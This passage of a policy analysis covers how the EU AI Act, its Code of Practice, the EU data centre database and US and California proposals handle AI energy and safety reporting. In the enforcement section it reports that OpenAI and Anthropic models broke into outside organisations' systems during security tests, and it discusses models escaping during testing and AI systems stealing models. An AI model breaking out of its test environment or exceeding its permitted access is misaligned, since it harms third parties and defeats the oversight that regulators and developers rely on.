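The argument that the energy item covers only training rests on its position in the annex. It is in a list of information about "the process for the development" of the model, directly after the item on the computing resources used to train it. A provider that does not know the energy used may base its figure on computing resources, and if it took them from the preceding item, the figure would cover only training. Ebert, Alder and colleagues read the annex this way, and *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (Le Goff, 2025) also concludes that the annex largely neglects inference. They all regard this as a serious defect. Ebert, Alder and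 colleagues cite measurements on the BLOOM family of open models, which needed between 200 million and 500 million queries to use as much energy as their training had. A service answering ten million queries a day would reach that number in 20 to 50 days.

There is also a textual argument for a broader reading. Annex XIII, on systemic risk, refers to energy consumption "for the training", so the legislators evidently knew how to limit the phrase to training, but they did not do so in Annex XI. The Form follows this reading. Its energy section covers training and inference, and a note explains that the two together make up the model's energy consumption. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) also describes the duty as covering "training and operations", although a news service's summary carries no legal weight.

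But the Form has no field for inference energy. Its note explains that this energy depends on things other than the model, so the provider reports only the operations needed for a benchmark task. That number reveals very little. A common approximation is two operations per parameter for each token generated, so for Llama 3.1 405B the task of generating 100,000 tokens would take:

2 × 405 billion × 100,000 = 8.1×10^16 FLOP

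The result mostly restates the number of parameters, which providers enter elsewhere in the Form. To convert it to kilowatt-hours, an official would need to know how efficiently the chips work when serving users and how many tokens they generate in a year, and the Form has no field for either.

Ebert, Alder and colleagues propose to fill this gap using another part of the Act. Providers must give downstream companies the technical information they need to build the model into a product, and this could include the computing that a typical query requires. Deployers, the businesses that use the systems, would then report their number of queries, perhaps as a monthly total. Ebert, Alder and colleagues accept that these provisions do not mention energy. Their proposal would produce a much more useful number than the Form does, but it needs a duty on deployers that the Act does not contain. The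 narrower reading of Annex XI seems slightly stronger on the wording alone. The Court of Justice could decide the point, since the Commission's interpretation does not bind it.

### The missing measurement method

Article 53(5) lets the Commission settle many of these questions through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. The act would set out how providers must measure and calculate compute and energy, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The Form's method fields apply until such an act exists.

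As preparatory work, the Commission invited bids in 2024 for a study on energy-efficient and low-emission AI. In April 2026 it opened a consultation to support that study, with a deadline of 15 May. The Commission asked developers, deployers and suppliers whether they could get the data needed to assess energy use and emissions, and which measures of model performance were suitable. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the work covers both training and inference and may lead to an energy and emissions label. The AI Office has promised to publish a summary of the answers without quoting individual respondents.

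A label that rated energy per query would favour a small model that gives poor answers, so it would have to compare energy use with how well the model does a task. Buyers would also have to see the label for it to be useful, and the Form's energy fields do not reach them.

Technical standards are late as well. The Commission has requested standards on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The standards bodies have not delivered them, and nobody has yet defined the detailed documentation requirements, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. White & Case notes that the Commission's first report on progress with these standards is not due until August 2028. Providers have therefore had to document their energy use since August 2025 without an official way to measure it.

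### What providers must report about dangerous capabilities

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft.

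Section 2 of Annex XI requires the provider to include the evaluation results in its technical file, along with the criteria, the metrics and how it identified the model's limitations. The provider may use public protocols or other methods. Neither Article 55 nor the annex names a test, a dangerous capability or a maximum acceptable score.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter contains much of the missing detail. It requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Ebert, Alder and colleagues argue that the Act's risk assessment should also include environmental harm, because the Act lists environmental protection alongside fundamental rights. The European Commission's July 2026 summary of the systemic risks, in *Commission starts enforcing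 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, mentioned threats to fundamental rights but not the environment.

The main document under this chapter is the Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the provider describes the model and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how large a safety margin is left, and what would undermine that reasoning. For each evaluation, the provider explains how it ran and scored the test and how it elicited the model's best performance. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which an official can read to judge whether a low score reflects a harmless model or a badly designed test.

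The provider sends the Model Report to the AI Office by the day it places the model on the market. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first submits an interim report. The provider must update the report when the justification in it no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

Signatories must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model and must include any reports these evaluators produce. A provider can skip outside evaluation only if the new model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

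The public gets a shortened version at most. The Code requires providers to publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove details that are commercially sensitive or would weaken their safeguards if published. This broadly matches the approach of Kolt and colleagues, who would give the government more information than they would give anyone else.

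### How precisely the Act and the Code define each duty

| | Energy use | Evaluation results |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, normally above 10^23 FLOP, except many open-source ones | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, including open-source ones |
| Result reported | A figure in MWh | Scores, samples and a written argument |
| Method | Any, if described | Any that meets the state of the art, if described |
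| Delivery to the AI Office | On request | By release, for signatories of the safety chapter |
| Independent check | None required | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Publication | Voluntary | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

The Code specifies closely what energy figure providers must report, but gives almost no detail on how they should arrive at it. An official can easily spot a missing figure or a wrong unit, but cannot safely compare figures from two companies. The safety chapter describes the required work at length, but lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk. An official can therefore tell that a provider skipped outside evaluation or supplied no samples, but will find it much harder to tell that a model is too dangerous to release.

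The difference is partly due to what is being measured. Every training run uses a definite quantity of electricity once it is decided what to include, so the Commission could make energy figures comparable with a few pages of rules, which Article 53(5) allows it to write. A fixed method for testing biological weapons capability would not last, because both the models and the best ways of testing them change quickly. Article 55 therefore refers to the state of the art.

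That flexibility also means that lawyers have to work out what the commitments require. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers just one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the Code, and uses the ordinary methods of legal interpretation to determine what the commitment means. It finds that the measure dividing responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance most needs clarification, and it provides a detailed checklist for that measure. This is one of the easier parts of the chapter, since it concerns how a company is organised and not how a model behaves.

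Neglect is a bigger problem for the energy duty than difficulty. The Commission has had the power to set a method since the Act became law, and it has published long guidance on counting compute, the hardest input to an energy estimate. A rule that also specified where to meter energy use, how to treat failed runs and which stages of training to include would remove most of the ambiguity.

### Who signed the Code

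The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These companies signed all three chapters. Google signed despite concerns that parts of the rules might slow approvals or expose trade secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It turned down the Transparency chapter, whose Form includes a one-line energy figure, even though the safety commitments it accepted are longer and more intrusive. xAI did not give energy as a reason, so its decision is weak evidence of how burdensome companies find energy reporting.

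Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". But Meta had already published chip-hours and emissions for its Llama models, which is more than the Code would have required it to make public. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories either.

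A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it complies. Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies, although the Commission can take the company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

Evidence from smaller developers is thin. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million documentation pages, a million discussions and 73 million recorded changes on Hugging Face, and found a little over 1,500 that mentioned the Act. Most statements about compliance assigned responsibility, often to the user, without explaining how anyone had complied. Some developers wrote that the Act did not apply because their model was not a general-purpose one. The search can't show how many companies have an energy figure on file, because Annex XI does not require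 them to publish it, but it suggests that the Act has prompted little voluntary disclosure.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €300 million. A company can be fined for breaching the duties, giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, or refusing it access to a model.

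Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. White & Case predicted that companies would hurry to release models before the cut-off. Developers replace their models often, so the extra time matters less each month. But the guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large initial training run as the same model, so a new version built on an old run might keep the later date.

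The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

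Energy does not seem to have been a priority. A Commission spokesman said the questionnaires concerned mostly safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report. The questionnaires may also have asked about energy, but no official has mentioned it. This is partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, and there was no comparable scandal about electricity.

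Those incidents have become the first serious test of the safety duties. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the same spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. It had found that the documents they provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

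Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model with systemic risk. The Commission has long interpreted this as covering the period before release. If that interpretation is rejected, the AI Office could lose authority over the period when a dangerous capability first appears.

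*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no infringement findings or fines against any provider of a general-purpose model, for either energy or safety.

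Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

The AI Office already has the legal power to check evaluation results. Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give them access. If a company reports that its model cannot help someone plan a cyberattack, officials can test the model on the same tasks. Energy figures are harder to check because officials cannot repeat a training run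 that cost tens of millions of euros or more, and access to the finished model would not reveal how much electricity the run used. The AI Office would have to obtain the chip-hour logs, electricity bills and cloud invoices, some of them from suppliers that the Act does not regulate.

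## Reporting by data centre: the EU database and American proposals

Another EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive (revised in 2023), already covers the suppliers that the AI Act leaves out. Since 2024, Article 12 of the directive has required operators of moderate-sized or larger data centres in Europe to report the centres' energy use, whether or not they do any work for AI companies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and does not mention AI. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed similar duties and a federal agency is preparing a survey. California considered a bill that organised reporting around the AI model rather than the data centre.

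### What European operators must file

The regulation applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. At 0.75 kilowatts per chip, the figure for the French supercomputer described earlier, fewer than 700 H100 chips would reach that threshold, so even a small AI cluster counts. Operators file a separate report for each data centre, even when several share a campus. Each report covers the previous calendar year. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, the second on 15 May 2025, and reports have been due every May since.

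Operators in some countries report through their own government's scheme. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* gives the example of Ireland, where an operator reports to the Irish regulator, which passes the data to the Commission.

Besides the data centre's name, owner, location and opening date, the operator reports 24 indicators. Eighteen concern energy and the environment, including total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, water use, reused waste heat and renewable power. Two measure the capacity of the servers and storage, and four measure data traffic.

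The measurement rules are far more exact than anything in the AI Act. Operators must meter total energy where the supply enters the data centre, before the switchgear that selects between the grid and other sources, and must count energy from backup generators separately. They must also meter the computing equipment's energy at the backup battery system, and the two readings together give the PUE. Operators must keep a record of their meters and the meters' locations for at least ten years. This would help an inspector, although the regulation does not require any independent check.

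The renewable energy indicators are also well designed. Operators report separately how much renewable energy comes from their own site, from power purchase agreements and from guarantees of origin, which are certificates that a buyer can get without buying the electricity. An official with all three numbers could see how much each contributes to a claim like Meta's zero market-based emissions.

But officials can learn little about AI from the database. Its measure of server capacity relies on SERT, an efficiency test for servers. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned the Commission that SERT does not capture the performance of accelerators, the class of chip that includes GPUs. None of the other indicators separates AI from ordinary web hosting. An official could guess that a data centre with huge energy use and little data traffic was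 training models, but could not confirm it from the report.

The public sees much less of this data than officials do. The Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU, such as the number of reporting data centres, their combined energy and water use and their average PUE. It gives national averages for a particular type or size of data centre only if at least three of that kind have reported. The top size band starts at 10 MW, so a 12 MW data centre and a 300 MW AI campus fall into the same group.

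### Who has filed, and what happens to those who don't

Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an article for the journalism group Investigate Europe, that about 770 data centres had submitted data by April 2026, only 36% of those eligible. That implies roughly 2,100 eligible data centres, nearly 1,400 of which had not reported. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the same percentage of reports were sound, the Commission would have sound reports from under 30% of eligible data centres.

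Two deadlines had passed by then, and Schmidt and Joyner do not give separate totals for them. The Commission's first analysis, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU*, dates from July 2025, so the 36% may mostly describe the first round. There is little sign of a dramatic improvement since. Hale reported in *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* (October 2026) that most data centres still did not disclose their water and electricity use.

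The rules allowed some of the gaps in the first round. An operator that could not measure an indicator for technical reasons could leave it out and explain why. This exemption covered total energy, computing energy, water and renewable power, so a first report could omit nearly everything the database was meant to collect. The exemption expired after one round.

Operators that never reported are not excused, but the regulation contains no penalty for them because the directive leaves penalties to each member state. EUDCA, the European data centre operators' association, warns its members that they must know the national requirements as well as the EU's. The same reporting form is therefore enforced under 27 national regimes, some presumably stricter than others.

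Germany went further than the EU required. Its Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, starts at 300 kilowatts instead of 500 and requires operators to publish their information as well as report it to the government. Data centres that open from July 2026 must also reach a PUE of 1.2 or lower. The newest section of the French supercomputer, at 1.21, would narrowly miss that limit. Fines under the German Act can reach €100,000, far less than the AI Act's €15 million, but they are attached to a measurable result. With the duty, described earlier, to tell each customer its share of the energy, German law comes closest to linking a data centre's measured energy use to the company that trains the model.

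### How the secrecy clause got into the regulation

Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres".

The European Commission's first draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), dates from December 2023. The Commission's database would have shown the public only totals and averages, but the draft had no paragraph on confidentiality and no instructions for officials if a journalist or resident asked for one data centre's figures. In January 2024 DIGITALEUROPE proposed a paragraph classifying the data as commercially confidential under the two EU laws people would normally use to make such a request, one on access to EU documents and the other on access to environmental information.

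The final text of March 2024 contains that classification almost word for word. Recital 12, which explains it, also follows the lobby group's draft closely. Schmidt and Joyner report that Microsoft had proposed an identical amendment, as does AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*.

The industry did not get everything it wanted, as a comparison of DIGITALEUROPE's submission with the final text shows:

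| Request in January 2024 | Final text in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Keep each data centre's reported figures confidential | Included |
| Keep calculated ratios, such as PUE, confidential too | Not in the clause |
| Erase all reported data within two years | Not included |
| Remove ten indicators, such as floor area and data traffic | Eight stayed and two went |
| Wait until 2026 for data from tenants of shared data centres | Reports due from the first round, with some estimates allowed |

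Two of the lobby group's members, Siemens and Danfoss, disagreed with the request to remove some of the indicators. Both companies sell equipment for data centres.

The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, which is partly true. The public side of the database was always going to show only totals and averages. But the draft described the figures as information that data centres had made public, and told the operators of shared data centres to publish theirs. DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to remove the word "publish", and the final article does not contain it, although a recital still mentions publication by operators. The draft also let officials judge each request for a data centre's figures on its merits, but after the change they had to refuse. In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind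 them of this obligation.

DIGITALEUROPE's reasons support a narrower clause than the one it got. It argued that a rival could work out a cloud company's hardware and services from the number of racks, and that figures for energy and data traffic might show attackers which sites were important. It was most concerned about data traffic and the amount of data stored and processed. Neither argument is a reason to keep a town from knowing how much water a data centre uses. A clause that kept traffic and server capacity confidential but let energy and water figures be published would have met most of the objections.

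People close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner another reason, that operators might stop reporting if the figures became public. But 64% of operators already don't report, so the problem has limited room to get worse, and a fine is the usual response to a company that ignores a legal duty. The concern is still real where enforcement is weak, because a company that faces no penalty can avoid the burden of reporting by staying silent.

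Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. The EU's directive on environmental information bars authorities from using commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions into the environment. It is unclear how far this rule covers energy data, because energy use is not itself an emission. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the database as a source on carbon dioxide emissions, but operators report energy use, from which others could estimate emissions, rather than the emissions themselves.

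Lighthouse Reports, another group of investigative journalists, filed its complaint with the treaty's compliance committee in September 2026. In May, 35 Green and Socialist members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to delete the clause, according to Euronews (2026).

The clause may be weaker than either side assumes, because it binds only the Commission and national governments. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) concludes that the confidentiality duty extends to national reporting systems, but that too concerns what the authorities do with the data. Article 12 of the directive separately requires governments to make operators publish specified facts about their data centres, with an exception for trade secrets. A government could therefore keep its own copy of a report secret and still require the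 operator to publish the energy figure on a website, though the operator would probably reply that its energy use was a trade secret.

### Labels from 2027

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published the next stage, its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It would give individual data centres above 500 kilowatts a sustainability label. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and the Commission expects the first labels in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

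The labels would be the first official information the scheme gives the public about named data centres. Lighthouse Reports objects that they show efficiency ratios and conceal the amounts used. A data centre with 1 MW of computing and a PUE of 1.2 draws 1.2 MW in total. One with 300 MW of computing and the same PUE draws 360 MW, 300 times as much, but would earn the same rating on that measure. A buyer comparing two cloud companies might reasonably want the ratio, but neighbours and grid planners need to know how much electricity a data centre uses.

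The campaign group WeMove (*Write to MEPs*, 2026) asked supporters to lobby against the scheme because, it argued, the scheme again keeps each data centre's environmental impact confidential. Journalists have started to produce their own numbers. In December 2026, Schmidt and Joyner's *Revealed* estimated energy, water and emissions for thousands of data centre projects across Europe. Officials in Brussels already hold figures for the sites that have reported, but the public can only estimate them.

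### Three bills in Congress

American federal law has no equivalent of the EU database, although an older programme collects emissions from large industrial sites. Three bills show how quickly congressional proposals have hardened:

| | AI Environmental Impacts Act of 2024 | AI Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 | Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who volunteers | Operators of AI data centres above 50 MW | Data centres of 25 MW or more, with or without AI |
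| To whom | A system designed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), every year | Energy Department and EPA, every year |
| Penalty | None | Possible after six months without a report, with no amount set | Up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for knowing failures |

The 2024 bill did not define which data centres it covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes how the bill changed in the 2026 version, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in the House on 8 June. Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version a day later with four Democratic cosponsors. The bill has not passed, but Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Barragán sits on one of the two committees considering it.

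The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) would require each operator to report the "full range of environmental impacts" of its AI data centres. The EPA would write the detailed requirements, covering electricity by source, PUE, water, pollution, noise and "carbon intensity per task", among other things. Reports would have to be detailed enough for the agency to verify, and it would publish them online, except for confidential commercial information. This exception could become as important as the European secrecy clause, but it is better designed because someone has to decide that a particular item is confidential, whereas the EU database treats everything about an individual data centre as confidential from the start.

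The bill's 50 MW threshold is 100 times the EU's, although it counts the power of the whole facility and the EU's counts only the computing equipment. The cluster of 24,000 chips on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 would draw about 22 MW, including cooling, at the French supercomputer's rate, so a site that held only that cluster would be exempt. The largest training runs of 2025 drew more than 100 MW, so the bill would cover the sites of recent frontier runs if each run took place at a single site. The bill also counts connected sites as one, so an operator could not get under the threshold by dividing a campus.

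The bill's enforcement is weak in three ways. It sets no deadline for the EPA to finish writing the requirements, and without them an operator would hardly know what to report. It provides no extra money for the work, as Broadband Breakfast points out. And it allows a penalty only when an operator has submitted no report at all for six months after the due date. If a report is careless or incomplete, the EPA must seek corrective action but cannot fine the operator under the bill. Other federal laws punish deliberate lies to the government, but a company that wanted to reveal little could avoid the bill's penalty by submitting a thin report on time.

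Senator Mark Warner's bill, the third in the table, is much tougher on this point. The law firm King & Spalding describes it in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The daily penalties apply to inaccurate and materially misleading reports as well as missing ones. A 180-day default could cost $9 million if negligent and $18 million if knowing. The bill would also void any confidentiality agreement that blocked a required disclosure, which matters because data centre developers depend on utilities, water authorities and landlords for the information.

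New data centres would have to file estimates at least 180 days before they opened. This worries lawyers because the bill penalises negligence, and nobody can know a building's first-year electricity use exactly. More seriously, the bill does not say which federal agency would impose the fines. States could choose to enforce the rules, but if a state declined, there might be no one to collect the fine of $100,000 a day. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the congressional session ended.

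### The federal energy survey

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, may set up energy reporting by data centre before Congress does. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centres in those regions and asked each to report on at least one centre. The questions cover energy sources, electricity use, the site, the servers and the cooling.

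The EIA told Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley that it plans a mandatory national survey after the pilots. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, adds that the agency would survey at least three more states first. As of April, the agency had not published a national timeline or explained how it would enforce the survey.

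The EIA exists partly because voluntary reporting failed during the 1973 oil embargo. The US government relied on figures that energy companies chose to provide, and a witness told Congress that nobody could give an objective account of the shortage. Congress then created the agencies that became the EIA. Maksimov uses this history in *Information Is Power*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, to argue that Congress should now order the agency to collect data centre figures.

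Maksimov also shows that the companies disclose little voluntarily. Of thirteen major AI data centre operators that researchers examined in 2024, only Google revealed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported figures for their data centres separately from the rest of the company. Amazon could publish a single figure covering its data centres, grocery stores and warehouses.

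### AB 222, a bill that began with models

As it stood in April 2025, California's AB 222 would have required reporting by model. A developer would have had to publish the energy used to develop any model that took more than 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, before using the model commercially or offering it to others. The developer would have had to post the figure on its website in megawatt-hours, free of charge and in terms an ordinary person could understand, along with the share of the energy generated in California. Under the AI Act's Annex XI, companies must record the same figure but do not have to publish it.

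The bill would also have required data centres of 5 MW or more to register with the California Energy Commission, which would have set efficiency standards for them. State regulators would have had to limit how much of the cost of new data centres fell on other electricity customers.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 222* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 May 2025, lists the bill's supporters and opponents. The Sierra Club, California Environmental Voters and the Center for AI and Digital Policy supported the bill. The opponents included the industry groups TechNet and the Data Center Coalition, the California Chamber of Commerce and two groups representing electrical and utility workers. The bill had already passed the Assembly's energy committee by 13 votes to 5.

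Opponents argued first that the figures would expose trade secrets. Under California law, a trade secret must have economic value because others do not know it. The committee's staff doubted that energy use qualified, noting that Google had disclosed the total energy it used to train language models in 2022 and 2023 without apparent harm, and that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, had gained from showing that it used less energy than its rivals. These examples are fair, but the staff did not address the stronger objection that a rival could work out a training run's compute from its energy use.

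The security argument was weaker. Opponents said that Virginia had dropped a similar bill because of national security concerns. The committee's staff found that the bill's author had withdrawn it at a hearing, and that nothing in the archive linked this to security. They also pointed out that California already requires buildings over 50,000 square feet, including data centres, to report their energy use. In 2023, 59 data centres of that size did so, and the state shows the data on a public map, with no major security problems reported. California's experience also counts against the EU's secrecy clause, which rests partly on the same fear.

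The opponents' best argument was that data centres do many things at once, which makes it difficult to isolate the energy used to train AI models. The earlier calculations suggest that a developer with good chip-hour logs can estimate it reasonably closely. But the bill did not define which energy use to isolate. Its text referred to energy used "to develop" a model, while the staff analysis mostly discussed training. At a company like OpenAI, which uses most of its research computing on experiments, counting all development energy could multiply the reported figure by four or more.

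Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, agreed to amendments that softened the duty on developers to "calculate" their energy use, requiring them to "estimate" it instead. From 2027, developers would also report each year how much energy they had used to run each model, excluding energy used by others who ran an openly released model themselves. This would have filled the gap in the EU's form, which has no field for the energy used in serving customers. The committee's summary lists no penalty for a developer that published nothing.

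### Why lawmakers choose the building

California began with training energy in AB 222, but the laws it signed in September 2026 regulate data centres. The EU database and both 2026 bills in Congress are also organised around data centres. This makes administrative sense because a data centre has an address, a grid connection, permits in its operator's name and a meter that the utility already reads every month. A model has none of these, and its developer may have trained it on rented chips in a building its staff have never visited.

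The people who most want the figures also tend to care where the energy is used. Maksimov describes an incident in Virginia in which a voltage fluctuation made 60 data centres switch to their own generators at once. The sudden drop in demand left the grid with too much electricity, and its operators urgently had to reduce power plants' output. To prepare for another such incident, they need to know where each data centre is and how it behaves, and the name of the model inside would not help them much.

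When reporting is done by building, the necessary information is still split between businesses. In a colocation data centre, customers install their own servers in rented space, so the operator has the meter and the customers know what the machines are. DIGITALEUROPE objected that customers would have to give confidential data to another business. The regulation addresses this concern by letting the operator collect the data through an anonymous internal system. That works for a building's total, but by design it removes the information that would link energy use to a particular AI developer.

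### What a building's total hides

A training run can be impossible to identify from these reports even if every operator reports honestly. Suppose a developer divides the 240 GWh run from the first section equally among three campuses and starts it on 1 December. Each campus uses 80 GWh over 100 days, about 25 GWh in the first calendar year and 55 GWh in the second. A campus with a steady load of 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year, so the run would be about 3% of the energy it reports for the first year and 6% for the second. That is too little to distinguish from a busy season for ordinary customers.

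The EU database also omits training done outside the EU, because it covers only data centres located there, while the AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever they were trained. A model trained in Texas and used in Paris would have its training energy reported under Annex XI but not in the database. Company-level reports, such as those under California's emissions law SB 253, would cover training in any country, but they combine the training run with everything else the company does.

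Safety regulators could not organise reporting by data centre, because the ability to help someone build a weapon belongs to a model and stays with it when the developer copies the weights to another building. An inspector would learn almost nothing about that ability even from complete information on a data centre's power supply.

Maksimov proposes a compromise for energy, under which operators would report training and inference separately for each data centre. During training, power use can jump or fall in under a second as the chips alternate between computing and saving their progress, while inference is steadier and follows users' daily habits. An operator might be able to tell them apart from meter readings, without asking its customers what they are doing. The reports would show how much training happens in each building, which may be enough for grid planning, but they would still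 combine final runs with failed experiments, and one developer's models with another's.

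## What older emissions-reporting laws achieved

AI energy rules are too new for anyone to have measured whether they change what companies do. Two greenhouse gas reporting mandates have a longer record: the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which began in 2010, and a 2013 British rule for listed companies. Neither limits emissions, so researchers have used both to test whether mandatory reporting achieves anything by itself.

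### How the American programme works

In 2008 Congress funded the EPA to write the American emissions-reporting rule. A national carbon price had considerable support at the time, and officials would have needed emissions figures to design one. Congress never enacted a carbon price, but the reporting went ahead. A refinery, cement works or power plant normally has to report if it emits at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. To stop reporting, a facility must stay below 25,000 tonnes for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three.

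The threshold applies only to a site's own emissions, so a data centre on grid electricity would normally stay under it. A data centre that burned gas in its own turbines, emitting 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, would reach 25,000 tonnes after generating 50 gigawatt-hours, which is equivalent to a steady load of less than 6 megawatts for a year.

The EPA also prescribes how to calculate the figure, and it sets stricter requirements for large emitters. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) describes four tiers for carbon dioxide from burning fuel. In the lowest tier, the facility multiplies the mass of fuel by a standard factor. In the highest, it must install equipment that measures the carbon dioxide continuously, at a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer of any size can choose its own method but must describe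 it.

Many facilities have to report separately for each boiler or furnace. The EPA received 766 letters about the main fuel-burning category, most of them from manufacturers who argued that reporting anything more detailed than a site total would cost too much and expose business secrets. AI developers now make much the same complaint about reporting figures for individual models.

The EPA checks the reports itself and doesn't require an outside audit. Its software warns of likely errors as a facility enters its data, and the agency runs more electronic checks after submission. Officials can ask the facility to explain anything that looks odd. The EPA then publishes each facility's figures on an interactive map and in spreadsheets. The underlying database received just over 100,000 page views between January 2013 and June 2020, or about 1,100 a month, which is modest for data covering half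 of US emissions.

### Penalties and the plan for repeal

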